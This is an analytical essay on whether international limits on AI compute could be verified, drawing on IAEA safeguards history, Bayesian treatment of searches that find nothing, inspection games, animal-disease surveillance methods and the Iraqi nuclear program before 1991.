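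The Secretariat replied, in papers for the board in 2013 and 2014, that the concept gave inspectors no new rights and applied to every state with a safeguards agreement. Differences in treatment would depend on objective factors, such as a state's nuclear industry, its type of agreement, the quality of its accounting system and its cooperation with inspectors. Acquisition path analysis would consider what a state was technically able to do, not what it intended.

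Most of the open conflict subsided after that. According to a 2025 IAEA report, a General Conference resolution welcomed the clarifications in the 2014 paper and noted that the Secretariat would keep the board informed. The agency has introduced software to make path analysis more consistent across countries. The European Union supports the concept, though in 2026 it was still looking forward to "additional information" about how the agency was developing it.

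The Secretariat answers the charge of discrimination better than the charge of subjectivity. A country with an enrichment plant has options that a country with one small reactor lacks, so it makes sense to inspect them differently. But staff still have to judge how cooperative a government has been and whether an unexplained discrepancy is worrying. A strict checklist for declared plants would leave less room for judgment, but a similar approach failed in Iraq.

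The concern about intelligence is harder to dismiss. Blix accepted in 1991 that governments might supply information for ulterior motives, but thought refusing it would be a worse mistake. An AI verifier would face the same problem more acutely, because much of the evidence about secret data centers in China would probably come from American intelligence, and vice versa.

### What would carry over to AI compute

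An AI inspectorate could copy much of this procedure. It could require each state to declare its chips and data centers, the imports, factories and electricity supplies that a hidden data center would need, and, in place of ten-year nuclear plans, its plans for new data centers and chip factories. Analysts could list the ways a state might obtain undeclared compute, such as leaving old chips out of its first declaration, smuggling in new ones, removing chips from declared sites or making them in a secret factory. They could then check whether purchases, power use and construction fit the state's account.

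The inspectorate could also separate its conclusions as the IAEA does. It would limit its finding to declared compute if a state admitted inspectors only to declared data centers, and could make a finding about all compute only if the state granted wider access. The IAEA's experience with small quantities protocols suggests that the inspectorate should draw no conclusion about a state whose exemptions prevent it from checking.

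The most obvious gap is the lack of a treaty. The IAEA gets its rights from agreements with governments, and it counted 191 states with safeguards agreements in force in June 2025. No comparable agreement exists for AI chips. Even in the nuclear field, 25 years passed between the standard agreement of 1972 and the protocol that gave inspectors better tools for checking whether states' declarations were complete.

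An AI verifier would also lack a material balance. INFCIRC/153 calls material accountancy "a safeguards measure of fundamental importance", and accountancy depends on a verified opening inventory. No one has a verified inventory of the world's chips, and smugglers have already moved many of them out of sight. Chips would be easier to count than uranium in one respect, because inspectors can read the serial numbers on whole chips and do not have to allow for errors in weighing or chemical analysis.

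The IAEA can also draw on decades of files about each country. In 2024 it was still disputing with Iran how much uranium was missing from experiments done at one laboratory between 1995 and 2000. Inspectors could raise the discrepancy because they could compare their own measurements with figures Iran had declared in 2003 and 2004. An AI inspectorate would begin with almost no files, and governments would want its answer quickly. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, the United States and China become confident about each other's chips within a year of the deal. The IAEA took more than ten years to reach the broader conclusion for two less powerful countries, the United Arab Emirates and Morocco.

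Inspecting the most powerful states may be the hardest part of the IAEA's system to copy. The five countries that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognizes as nuclear powers accept safeguards voluntarily. Each gives the IAEA a list of eligible facilities, and the IAEA selects some of them. In 2023 it applied safeguards at only ten facilities across all five countries. It drew no conclusion about undeclared material in any of these countries, since they may legally have nuclear weapons and keep military material outside safeguards. The United States and China are among the five, so the IAEA has never attempted such a conclusion for the two countries that would matter most in an agreement on AI.

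## The case that absence cannot be certified

The IAEA concludes that "all nuclear material remained in peaceful activities" when it has "found no indications" to the contrary. Skeptics think no verifier could justify the same inference for AI compute. Inspectors can prove that a state is cheating by finding one undeclared hall full of chips, but to prove that it is complying, they must rule out every place where chips could be and every way the state could have obtained them.

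### Hiding from a known search

A state that hides chips can study the verifier's methods before choosing a site. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes ten methods and suggests how a state might evade them. Five of the ten need no permission from the suspected state.

| What the verifier watches | How a state might evade it |
|---|---|
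| Electricity use | Mask the data center's consumption, or put it inside a power plant |
| Satellite and infrared images | Build underground and pump the heat into a large body of water |
| Reports from insiders | Impose secrecy and keep the organization small |
| Customs records | Make the chips at home, or use older ones |
| Payments | Buy through shell companies |

Wasil and colleagues concede that no single method is foolproof, but they expect a combination to cover the gaps. Some ways of evading detection also make others harder. For example, a government that buries a data center needs construction crews, so it can't keep the number of people who know about it very small.

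The difference between presence and absence also works against a cheating state, because the verifier needs only one find and the state has to keep its secret for as long as the chips run. Skeptics can answer that a state that knows which methods the verifier uses will look for a site that escapes all of them. That answer is weaker if intelligence agencies have methods the state doesn't know about.

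### Why hidden sites are the weak point

Koopmanschap and Barten make the most systematic argument on the skeptics' side, though they are not outright skeptics. They start from the principle that any computing capacity large enough to break an agreement must be under control. Verifiers therefore have to police the chips they monitor, track new chips, and find hidden ones.

They then consider how each of these three jobs changes as an agreement covers smaller amounts of compute. Policing monitored chips gets more expensive but not fundamentally harder, because inspectors monitor each chip individually. If cameras and sensors leave some doubt, inspectors can cut the power to the building. Tracking new chips depends on a handful of chip factories and suppliers, where governments could halt production if tracking failed.

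Both jobs therefore have a crude last resort, but finding hidden chips does not, because inspectors can't switch off a building they don't know about. Smaller sites also look more like ordinary buildings and employ fewer people. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that searchers could still find most sites of about 10,000 H100e if nobody was trying to hide them, but that nobody could rule out sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e if a state was hiding them.

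Scher and colleagues propose a limit of 16 H100e, which is about 600 times smaller than the size at which detection starts to fail. At that limit, inspectors might well see only the sites a state chose to show them.

Supporters of chip counting accept much of this, which is partly why they favor that method. Scher and Thiergart note that a state could hide a cluster without building new sites by spreading it among ordinary data centers. Roughly 500 data centers worldwide already have more than 10 megawatts of power capacity.

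Koopmanschap and Barten do not conclude that verification is hopeless. The 10,000 figure comes from a single analysis of public data, and they acknowledge that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

However, they consider only technical feasibility, and their confidence about the other two jobs depends on the generous assumption that governments carry out the measures successfully. They do not examine how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement. A skeptic would object that the government most likely to hide compute also controls the factories, customs offices and police that are supposed to track it. If that government diverted new chips, the verifier would have to repeat its initial search year after year.

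### Who calls AI limits unverifiable

Some security analysts go further and say that nobody could verify any limit on AI. One is Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who led policy on AI and China in President Biden's National Security Council and was previously the State Department's lead expert on arms control with Russia. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, written before a summit in Beijing, he predicted that China would probably refuse meaningful limits and that any agreement "would be impossible to verify".

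His evidence is mainly about China's conduct. He says that at the only US-China AI safety dialogue under Biden, in 2024, the United States sent technical experts and China sent diplomats who complained about chip export controls. He also considers China's record on arms control commitments poor. These are reasons to expect cheating, but they do not show that inspectors would miss it.

McGuire also argues that China would be far more likely to comply if the United States had a much larger lead, because Beijing would then "fear detection and reprisal". Beijing would have no reason to fear detection if detection were impossible, so his case against verification makes more sense as a judgment about present conditions, in which he thinks China neither wants a deal nor fears the consequences of breaking one.

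Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, offer a more general reason. Michaela Dodge is a scholar at the National Institute for Public Policy, another American think tank, and Michael Hochberg is a physicist who has founded several semiconductor companies. They write that "proprietary technological models make effective verification impossible". Their paper also points out that one AI model can write a legal brief in the morning and a phishing campaign at noon, with nothing for an inspector to see. (They say that Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, largely wrote the section containing that example.)

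This is a serious objection to rules about how people use AI, but it has less force against limits on compute, since inspectors can count chips without knowing what anyone runs on them. Dodge and Hochberg reply in effect that chips leak too. Singapore charged three men with fraud in February 2025 over servers containing restricted Nvidia chips. Reuters found at least eleven Chinese entities seeking access to restricted American chips through cloud services. A verifier could search all of China without finding a chip that a Chinese company rents abroad.

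Yet they blame lax enforcement for the leaks and recommend stricter American controls, including on chips that have already left the factory. If the United States could track chips well enough to enforce those controls, a verifier could use the same records. But export controls can slow a rival even if some chips get through, while a verifier certifying absence has to account for those chips.

Others limit their doubts to the present. Jeremie and Edouard Harris founded Gladstone AI, which assessed catastrophic AI risk for the American government. They expect a deadly AI accident to push Trump and Xi to order a halt. Jeremie Harris told Liron Shapira in an interview that the United States would then have to make sure China had stopped, and that the technology to do so confidently does not exist today (Shapira, *"AI Chernobyl" Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*).

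*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), by researchers at Oxford, concludes that many agreements could be verifiable even under deliberately pessimistic technical and political assumptions. The researchers think governments could verify rules on AI work in data centers within a few years if they made a serious effort. One scheme they describe requires special hardware inside those data centers, so it could catch a forbidden job at a known site but would not by itself reveal an unknown site.

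Even good technology might not be enough if the politics are wrong. In an analysis of military AI, Uppsala University (2026) attributes past successes in arms control verification to a rare combination of mutual trust and high mutual vulnerability, and argues that this opportunity has passed. New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026 with no successor in sight.

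Shlomit Wagman, a fellow at Harvard's Kennedy School, argues in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (2026) that a pact does not require trust, only enough confidence on each side that the other is also constrained. But without trust, the two governments have to rely more on the verifier for that confidence.

### Whether a false certificate is worse than none

A false certificate of absence does the most damage to the state that keeps its promises. Dodge and Hochberg argue that American courts and institutions would enforce an AI treaty at home, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure nobody in China obeyed it. They add that past arms control treaties limited what the United States could learn about the weapons covered, while a rival that ignored the treaties learned more. A government that believed a false certificate could therefore lose its lead and some of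 its ability to notice the loss.

A mistaken clean finding could also make further cheating easier. If an AI verifier then relaxed its inspections, as the IAEA usually does after a clean finding, the cheat could more easily take chips from declared data centers.

A false certificate can be worse than none. Suppose a government would gain one unit from mutual restraint, compared with continuing to race, and would lose nine units if it held back while its rival cheated. If q is the chance that the rival is cheating, restraint is the better choice only when (1 − q) × 1 is greater than q × 9, so q must be below 10%. If the true chance is 20% but an overconfident certificate leads the government to believe it is 5%, the government holds back and, on average, loses. Without the certificate, it would have kept racing and avoided that loss.

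The result depends on how bad the race would be, because a government that thinks an unrestrained race could end in catastrophe has more to gain from restraint. If the gain from mutual restraint were as large as the loss from being cheated, restraint would be worthwhile as long as the chance of cheating stayed below 50%. People who fear superintelligence more than they fear China can therefore accept a much weaker certificate than people who fear China more.

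The objection is also weaker against a certificate that states its uncertainty. If the verifier honestly reported a 20% chance of cheating, the government in the example would know not to rely on the agreement. Skeptics can fairly doubt that politicians would read the certificate so carefully, especially if they had staked their reputations on the deal.

Dodge and Hochberg cite Germany's violations of the Treaty of Versailles, but this example supports a worry about enforcement rather than false reassurance. By their own account, the other parties knew about the violations and lacked the political will to respond, so a better certificate would not have helped them.

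### Living with some doubt

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so the two governments discussed on-site inspections. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three a year, and Washington wanted seven. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) uses this dispute to argue that science alone cannot determine how much verification is enough. Each number was a political judgment about how much doubt a government should accept.

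Mark Daley, the chief AI officer at Canada's Western University, agrees with the skeptics that "we will not prove the negative." He thinks an agreement only needs to detect serious cheating early enough for other states to respond. Similarly, Wasil and colleagues want methods that would very probably expose a violation before the violator gained a meaningful advantage.

Under that standard, a state could hide some chips without defeating the agreement, provided cheating on a useful scale was too risky to be worthwhile. Baker and colleagues think whistleblowers and tracking each chip from owner to owner could work even if a state split its AI development among fairly small clusters. They also suggest checking declared data centers for hidden rooms and getting information from suppliers of specialized data center parts.

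A verifier may find a hidden cluster too late. A large enough cluster could finish a forbidden run within weeks, and the state could then copy the model. Daley warns that a verifier that discovers the run only after that point has provided "information, not a warning". Nuclear inspectors at least look for material that a state must keep somewhere.

He also describes a feedback loop that could keep governments from agreeing on how much doubt to accept. To check a training run, inspectors might want to see how many chips a site has, how they are connected and how heavily they are used. This information could also reveal how quickly the country can mobilize its compute and which sites do national security work. The country therefore restricts access, which leaves more doubt, and opponents of the deal at home demand still more access. Better software for analyzing the data would help both inspectors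 and spies.

Opponents of the test ban used doubt in this way, pointing out that a state could muffle a nuclear explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. They were right, but supporters could reply that this would be difficult to do and dangerous to be caught doing. Daley expects opponents of AI limits to present every imaginable hiding place as proof that verification is impossible. He proposes designing monitoring that reveals as little as possible beyond compliance, and having both sides test the methods together before they negotiate. Scientists did this for nuclear tests, but it took two decades.

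The 1963 test ban treaty prohibited nuclear tests everywhere except underground. Governments could do something similar with AI by setting the compute threshold at a level verifiers can check, if hidden programs below that level would do little harm.

### Where the three positions divide

Supporters of chip counting, supporters of an IAEA-style finding and skeptics disagree partly about politics and acceptable risk. They also disagree about several factual questions:

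- How much should a search that finds nothing reduce a government's suspicion, if the rival knew how the verifier would search?
- How often were past inspectors right when they found nothing? The case for copying the IAEA depends heavily on this record.
- Can auditors trace nearly all the AI chips that already exist?
- Could a state make AI chips in a secret factory?
- How small must a data center be before a determined state can hide its heat, power use and staff?
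- How long does a clean finding remain reliable as chips move, factories produce more and training methods improve?
- How many hidden chips would give a state a dangerous advantage? A verifier who can rule out only 100,000 H100e might satisfy a government worried about millions, but not one worried about a few hundred.

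## How much a search that finds nothing should change a verifier's mind

A search that finds nothing should make governments considerably more confident that there is no hidden data center if inspectors had a 90 percent chance of finding one, but it should barely change their minds if the chance was 10 percent. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in light of new evidence, quantifies the difference.

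### The arithmetic of a failed search

The calculation needs two numbers. The prior, p, is the probability that the verifier gives to a hidden program before the search. The detection probability, d, is the chance that the search would find the program if there was one. A search finds nothing either because there is a program and inspectors missed it, which has probability p(1 − d), or because there is no program, which has probability 1 − p. The posterior, the probability of a hidden program after the failed search, is therefore

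p(1 − d) / (p(1 − d) + 1 − p)

Suppose the probability p that a country has a hidden program is 20% before the search, and the probability d that inspectors would find such a program is 90%. Among 1,000 such countries, 200 have a hidden program, and inspectors find 180 of them and miss 20. They also find nothing in the 800 countries without one. Of the 820 countries where inspectors find nothing, 20, or 2.4%, are therefore hiding a program. If d is only 50%, inspectors miss 100 programs, and 100 of the 900 countries where they find nothing, or 11%, are hiding one.

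| Prior | After a failed search with d = 10% | d = 50% | d = 90% | d = 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.5% | 2.6% | 0.5% | 0.05% |
| 20% | 18% | 11% | 2.4% | 0.2% |
| 50% | 47% | 33% | 9% | 1% |

How good the search must be depends on how suspicious the government was beforehand. Suppose restraint is in a government's interest only if the chance that its rival is cheating is below 10%. If the government initially puts that chance at 20%, a search that finds nothing will bring its estimate below 10% if the detection probability d is above about 56%. If it starts at 50%, d must be above about 89%.

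Inspectors are also more likely to find a large site than a small one, so using a single d for any hidden program can be misleading. Suppose the 20% prior consists of a 10% chance of one large site and a 10% chance of one small site, and that the search would find the large site 90% of the time and the small one 10% of the time. After a failed search, the chance of a large site falls to about 1%, while the chance of a small one stays at 10%. The verifier could then certify with 99% confidence that there is no large site, but with only 89% confidence that there is no site at all.

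### Why shared failure matters more than another method

If satellites, power records and whistleblowers each have an independent 50% chance of exposing an undeclared program, all three will miss it 12.5% of the time. Finding nothing would then lower a verifier's 20% prior that such a program exists to about 3%. Koopmanschap and Barten rely on this effect when they write that combining independent methods raises the chance of detecting sites of about 10,000 H100e.

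One precaution can defeat several methods at once. A loyal staff, for example, would defeat both whistleblower programs and interviews. A state might also put undeclared chips on a military base that has its own power plant. Inspectors could not enter, the electricity use would not appear in public grid records, and the staff would already be bound by secrecy laws.

Suppose there is a 20% chance that the state has found a precaution that defeats all three methods, and that otherwise they work independently as before. The program then escapes detection with probability 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125, or 30%, so a search that finds nothing lowers the verifier's probability that the program exists from 20% to only about 7%. Adding methods that the same precaution defeats would help little.

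| What the verifier has | Chance that the program escapes | Posterior from a 20% prior |
|---|---|---|
| Three independent methods | 12.5% | 3.0% |
| Three methods, 20% chance of shared failure | 30% | 7.0% |
| Five methods, 20% chance of shared failure | 22.5% | 5.3% |
| Any number of methods, 20% chance of shared failure | at least 20% | at least 4.8% |
| Three methods, 10% chance of shared failure | 21% | 5.0% |

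Halving the chance of shared failure helps more than adding two methods. Extra methods alone, however many, cannot bring the posterior as low as three independent ones would. A verifier with money to spend should therefore ask how a state could defeat all of the verifier's existing methods, and look for one that would still work. In the military base example, the right to inspect the base would help more than a better satellite.

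### What a random sample can rule out

Inspectors could also visit buildings at random. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that 10,000 to 30,000 data centers worldwide have a capacity above 0.1 megawatts, about what 100 H100e need. Suppose inspectors visit 300 of 30,000 and always recognize undeclared chips when they see them. If exactly one of the 30,000 is a hidden site, they have a 1% chance of finding it. Finding nothing would therefore lower a 20% prior that such a site exists to 19.8%. To have a 90% chance of finding the site, they would have to visit 27,000 buildings.

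The same 300 visits are much more informative about the share of bad sites. If 1% of the buildings on the list held undeclared chips, a random sample of 300 would miss all of them only about 5% of the time. An inspector who finds nothing can therefore say with 95% confidence that the share is below about 1%. Statisticians call this the "rule of three" because the 95% upper limit after n clean results is about 3/n.

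One percent of 30,000 sites is still 300 sites. With 100 H100e each, they would hold 30,000 H100e, which could do 10²⁶ FLOP in a little over three months at the speed assumed earlier.

Random visits are best at catching a state that has to use many small sites. A run of 10²⁷ FLOP in a year takes about 80,000 H100e, or 800 sites with 100 each, and 300 random visits would almost certainly reach at least one of them. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP in a year takes only about 80 H100e, which fit in one site, and the same 300 visits would have a 1% chance of reaching it. A state planning the larger run could put all its chips in one building to make random visits likely to miss them, but satellites have the best chance of spotting a building of that size.

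The estimate assumes that the hidden sites are among the buildings already known as data centers. But Koopmanschap and Barten point out that a load of 100 kilowatts looks like that of an ordinary mid-size commercial customer, of which there are millions. If inspectors had to draw their 300 buildings from a list of one million, their chance of reaching at least one of the 800 hidden sites would drop from near certainty to about 21%.

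### How veterinarians certify that a disease is absent

Veterinary officials face a similar problem when they want to show that a country is free of an animal disease, because they can't test every animal. They choose a "design prevalence", the level of infection that the survey is built to detect. If they set it at 1% of herds and use a perfect test, they need about 300 randomly chosen herds to have a 95% chance of finding at least one infected herd. If the test catches only half of infected herds, the chance falls to 78%. Either way, the survey gives much less assurance about infection below 1%.

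*Monitoring of chronic wasting disease (CWD) (IV)*, a study of surveillance for a disease of deer, defines the sensitivity of a surveillance system as the average probability of detecting at least one infected animal if the disease is present at or above a chosen level, called the design prevalence. Sensitivity corresponds to d, and the design prevalence corresponds to the size of hidden program that the verifier commits to finding.

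Martin, Cameron and Greiner published the method that most work on showing freedom from animal disease now follows in 2007. *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches for substantiating freedom from infection* calls it the current reference method. It uses a scenario tree, a diagram of the steps by which the authorities could detect an infected animal or herd, with a probability at each step. *Comparative assessment of passive surveillance in disease-free and endemic situation* applies such a tree to *Brucella melitensis*, a bacterium that infects livestock, in a system that depends on the people who look after the animals. For the system to detect an infection, the animal has to show signs, someone has to report them, and a laboratory has to test the suspected case.

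A verifier could draw a similar tree for whistleblowers. Suppose one employee at a hidden site has a 90% chance of realizing that the site is illegal, a 30% chance of then being willing to report it, an 80% chance of getting a message out and a 70% chance of being believed. These numbers are invented, but multiplying them gives about a 15% chance that the verifier receives and believes a report, half the probability of the least likely step. The tree also shows that, in this example, making employees more willing to report would help most.

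Officials can then combine several kinds of evidence. *Combining information from surveys of several species* estimated the probability that Sweden, Finland and mainland Norway were free of the parasite *Echinococcus multilocularis* from 2000 to 2009, using surveys of up to five animal populations. The calculation treats the surveys as independent, so it too could be wrong if they fail for a shared reason.

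In 2013 the European Union stopped classifying countries as free of classical scrapie, a disease of sheep and goats, and began classifying them as having a "negligible risk" of it. *Evaluation of the application of Slovenia*, an assessment of that country's request for the new status, explains that freedom from the disease cannot be proved absolutely. Confidence depends on the sample size, the accuracy of the test and the design prevalence, which is the lowest prevalence the survey is designed to detect.

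AI verifiers could borrow this approach, but infections differ from hidden data centers in two ways that make the veterinarian's job easier. An infectious disease that starts below the design prevalence will often spread until a survey can detect it, whereas a state with one hidden site can keep it at one. A state can also study the sampling plan before choosing where to hide a site, while a disease does not spread in response to the plan, even if a farmer may conceal a sick animal.

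### Looking in the likeliest places

Inspectors can do much better than random visits if they know where to look. *Using scenario tree modelling for targeted herd sampling* describes a Swiss program to show that cattle were free of two diseases. The program sampled as many farms as possible from the groups at highest risk, so that officials could test fewer herds for the same confidence.

The general theory comes from the American mathematician Bernard Koopman, who worked on submarine hunting for the US Navy during the Second World War. Lawrence Stone later developed it in *Theory of Optimal Search* (1975). The searcher divides the area into parts, estimates the chance that the target is in each, and spends the next hour where searching adds most to the chance of detection. A failed search of one part lowers the chance that the target is there and raises it everywhere else, so the searcher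 eventually moves on.

Suppose a verifier thinks that 3,000 of the 30,000 buildings look suspicious, perhaps because of their cooling equipment or owners, and that a hidden site, if there is one, has an 80% chance of being among them. Three hundred random visits within that group would have an 8% chance of finding the site, compared with 1% for visits spread over the whole list. If inspectors visited all 3,000 and found nothing, d would be 80%, a 20% prior would fall to about 5%, and any hidden site would have to be among the other 27,000 buildings.

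Those gains depend on the 80% figure being right. If the state knows what makes a building look suspicious, it will hide its compute in one of the other 27,000, and 3,000 targeted visits will find nothing. The same number of random visits would have a 10% chance of finding the compute.

### When the target chooses where to hide

Inspection games are mathematical models of this contest between an inspector with limited resources and an "inspectee" who has a legal duty and a reason to break it (*Recursive Inspection Games*, 2014). Researchers have applied them to arms control, tax audits and fare evasion.

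In *Verifying the absence of undeclared activities* (1996), Canty and Avenhaus used a game-theoretic model to work out how an inspectorate should divide its effort among places where a state might be hiding something. Their solution links the best probability of inspecting each place to a subjective assessment of its importance.

For example, a state might be able to hide 30,000 chips at a large site or 10,000 at a small one, while inspectors can visit only one site. If they always visit the large site because it matters more, the state will always use the small one and keep its 10,000 chips. If they choose at random, with a three-in-four chance of visiting the large site, the state can expect to keep 7,500 chips whichever site it uses (a quarter of 30,000 or three-quarters of 10,000).

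The inspectors can publish these odds, as long as the state doesn't know which site they will visit next. In *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games*, Avenhaus and Okada (1992) argue that, under reasonable assumptions, the inspected party obeys the rules when inspectors announce their procedures in advance.

The verifier still can't treat d as an average over places. In the example, inspectors would catch the state 75% of the time at the large site but only 25% of the time at the small one. Baker and colleagues say the same applies to whole verification systems, because a state that wants to avoid detection will break the rule whose violation is hardest to detect. The system is therefore about as strong as its weakest part. If inspectors have a 90% chance of finding a separate secret data center but a 30% chance of finding a hidden room in a declared one, d is closer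 to 30%, and a 20% prior falls only to 15%. Baker and colleagues note that this weakest-part rule doesn't account for small violations of several kinds that add up to a large one.

Inspection games also show how a modest d can be useful. Krieger, in a presentation to an IAEA conference, defines safeguards as effective if the state's best strategy is to comply. If being caught would hurt a state as much as a successful secret program would benefit it, complying is the better choice once d exceeds 50%. If being caught would hurt nine times as much, the threshold falls to 10%. A search that the state thinks could catch it therefore lowers p before inspections begin, provided the state also believes that other governments would punish it.

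### False alarms

Inspectors can miss undeclared compute, but they can also suspect innocent buildings. Scher and Thiergart warn that some ways of looking for underground data centers may not, on their own, distinguish them from other underground construction.

Suppose a method flags 90% of hidden sites and 5% of innocent ones. Applied to 30,000 buildings with one hidden site among them, it would flag about 1,500 innocent buildings. Inspectors would have to check every flagged building to be sure of keeping the 90% chance of detection. If they lacked the time and wrongly dismissed a third of real alarms, the detection probability d would fall to 60%. A search that found nothing would then lower a 20% prior that a hidden site exists to 9%, instead of 2.4%. A report of "no indications" could be the same in both cases.

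Veterinary researchers deal with this by assuming that follow-up testing removes every false alarm. In the Scandinavian and Finnish study of *Echinococcus*, each part of the surveillance system includes any further tests needed to settle a suspicious result. For AI, the equivalent would be a visit to every flagged building, which the state might refuse. Baker and colleagues list steps a verifier could take when evidence is ambiguous, such as asking for an explanation, investigating a particular site, using more intrusive methods and, in extreme cases, demanding that the state turn off its declared AI clusters. If those steps leave an alarm unresolved, the verifier can't honestly say that the search found nothing.

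A state can also exploit a limit on false alarms. *Cerium ruthenium low-energy antineutrino measurements for safeguarding military naval reactors* (2021) considers how inspectors could monitor a naval reactor by detecting antineutrinos, particles that reactors give off. Inspectors must keep false alarms below 5%, but the host country may vary the distance between the reactor and the detector within agreed limits, so it can choose distances that force inspectors to set a high alarm threshold. This makes a real violation easier to miss. The paper therefore looks for a detection probability that holds whatever the country does.

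Frequent false alarms also make compliance less attractive. *Quantifying Detection Probabilities for Proliferation Activities in Undeclared Facilities*, by Listner, Canty and colleagues, includes this effect in a model of nuclear safeguards, where each false accusation harms an innocent state. Suppose a false accusation does half as much harm as being caught cheating, and the harm of being caught equals the gain from cheating undetected. If an innocent state has a 20% chance of being accused, compliance is the better choice only when the detection probability d is above 55%, compared with 50% if there were no false accusations.

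### Who sets the prior

Nobody can measure p directly. American officials might put the chance that China would hide chips at 50%, while officials in a neutral country put it at 5%. If the same search, with a d of 90%, found nothing, the Americans would still put the chance of cheating at 9%, and the neutral officials would put it at 0.5%.

An international inspectorate faces an extra difficulty because its members expect equal treatment. Listner and colleagues conclude that a non-discriminatory method would have to give every state the same prior, "although this hardly reflects reality". Using the same prior for Haiti and Iran would be formally fair but would ignore most of what inspectors know, while using different priors would revive Russia's complaint that IAEA staff were judging governments subjectively.

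The verifier could avoid choosing p by reporting only what the search contributed. A failed search multiplies the odds of a hidden program by 1 − d, so a search with a d of 90% turns a prior of 20%, or odds of 1 to 4, into odds of 1 to 40. The verifier could write that its search would have found a site of 10,000 H100e nine times out of ten, and each government could apply that to its own prior. However, this would tell a cheating state which sizes of site were least likely to be found, and governments would still have to agree on d.

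### Why the detection probability is a judgment

For a declared nuclear plant, analysts can calculate the detection probability, d. Ward and Schneider (2016), in *A Game Theoretic Approach to Nuclear Safeguards Selection and Optimization*, simulate ways a state might misuse a uranium enrichment plant and use the resulting detection probabilities to work out how best to spend a limited inspection budget. They can do this because they know where the plant is and what inspectors measure there. Listner and colleagues call the same calculation for undeclared sites "an unsolved task", since a secret plant could be anywhere in the country and nobody is sure which signs would reveal it. They propose four ways to estimate d for such sites.

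| Approach | How it estimates d | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Analogy | Borrow the 90% that inspectors can reach at declared sites, and reduce it if they use only some of their methods | Almost impossible to check |
| Bayesian | List the signs a secret program would leave and simulate how often analysts would notice them | Needs priors and expert estimates |
| Historical | Count past programs that inspectors found and missed | Very few cases |
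| Process | Estimate the errors in planning, collecting, processing, analyzing and reporting information, then combine them | Still needs a figure for each stage |

The analogy approach assumes the answer. The process approach is more useful because it shows how small errors accumulate: if each of the five stages has a 5% chance of losing the evidence, the whole process misses a program about 23% of the time. But it assumes that the errors are independent, and a careful hider would try to make sure they aren't.

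Researchers have tested some methods of finding data centers, but on sites whose owners weren't trying to hide them. Koopmanschap and Barten call active concealment "under-investigated" and list it among the limits of their analysis. Public health researchers can sometimes check a model against what later happened. *Sub-national modelling of surveillance sensitivity to inform declaration of disease elimination* does this for the elimination of wild polio in Nigeria. No one has a comparable record for hidden AI data centers.

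Governments could get some evidence about d, the chance that a search finds a hidden cluster, by having one team hide clusters and another look for them. If the searchers found 18 out of 20, the best estimate of d would be 90%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 68% to 99%. A search that found nothing would then lower a 20% prior to somewhere between 0.3% and 7%. That range would apply only to the hiding methods the first team had thought of. A state with years to prepare and more at stake might hide clusters better, and it could copy whatever had worked in the exercise.

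A verifier that is unsure of d, the chance that a search would find undeclared compute if it existed, should use its average estimate rather than its highest. If it thinks d is equally likely to be 90% or 30%, the average is 60%, and a search that finds nothing lowers a 20% prior probability of undeclared compute to 9%. If it assumed 90%, the same search would lower that probability to 2.4%.

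## What past inspections that found nothing were worth

Nobody has inspected a country for hidden AI compute, so the closest evidence on how often clean findings are right comes from weapons inspections. Inspectors in Iraq and South Africa reported on nuclear programs whose extent later became largely known.

### Iraq before 1991

Iraq had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and declared a nuclear research center at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, where IAEA inspectors regularly checked two small reactors. On 27 November 1990, after Iraq had invaded Kuwait, the IAEA announced that it could account for all the material under safeguards, according to the British parliamentary record (Hansard, 1990). Two weeks later a minister declined to ask for a report on how reliable the inspection was, because the government had confidence in the IAEA's procedures.

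The announcement was probably accurate about the material, but Iraq was also running a secret program to enrich uranium for bombs. Davis and Kay, who were on the teams that later uncovered it, wrote in *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program* (1992) that it employed 7,000 scientists and 20,000 workers and cost $5 billion to $10 billion. Its main method was to send uranium ions through a magnetic field, which bends the path of the lighter uranium-235 more than that of uranium-238. A plant at Tarmiya, 45 km north of Baghdad, was to have 70 machines for this in its main building, and eight were running when the Gulf War began. At full capacity, the plant could have made enough highly enriched uranium for one or two bombs a year.

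Iraq had developed the early machines at Tuwaitha itself, in buildings that inspectors didn't visit. In PNNL's *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a former inspector recalls that Iraqi escorts took inspectors to only two or three facilities there, and that earth walls 30 to 40 meters high hid the rest. The IAEA had the authority to request special inspections elsewhere but never did so in Iraq, and Davis and Kay found no record of another government asking for one. The inspectors therefore had almost no chance of finding the enrichment program, so their clean reports should hardly have changed anyone's estimate of whether it existed.

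Better access might not have been enough, because foreign experts weren't looking for this technology. American engineers had struggled to scale it up during the Second World War, and specialists thought it an unlikely choice. To avoid suspicion, Iraq also ordered large iron parts from Europe in rough form and finished them at home. A verifier that watched only for the newest AI chips could similarly miss a state that used older chips or consumer graphics cards.

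Tarmiya was also large. Its substation could supply 175 megawatts, enough for roughly 175,000 H100e by Koopmanschap and Barten's estimate of the chips' power draw. During the Gulf War, analysts thought the site might be a centrifuge or missile plant. The first inspectors to visit thought it was a chemical plant until a Manhattan Project veteran recognized the layout in their photographs.

Inspectors learned much more after the war, when the UN Security Council gave them the right to go anywhere. Governments supplied intelligence, and an engineer who had fled Iraq described the enrichment project. Iraq frustrated every inspection attempted with six hours' notice or more. On 28 June 1991 a team arrived at a military compound unannounced. Guards kept the inspectors out but let some of them climb a water tower, from which they saw about 100 trucks leaving by the back. Others drove around the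 compound and photographed the convoy while Iraqi guards shot at them. Iraq later showed inspectors a substitute convoy, and they spent two days confirming that the photographed equipment wasn't on it.

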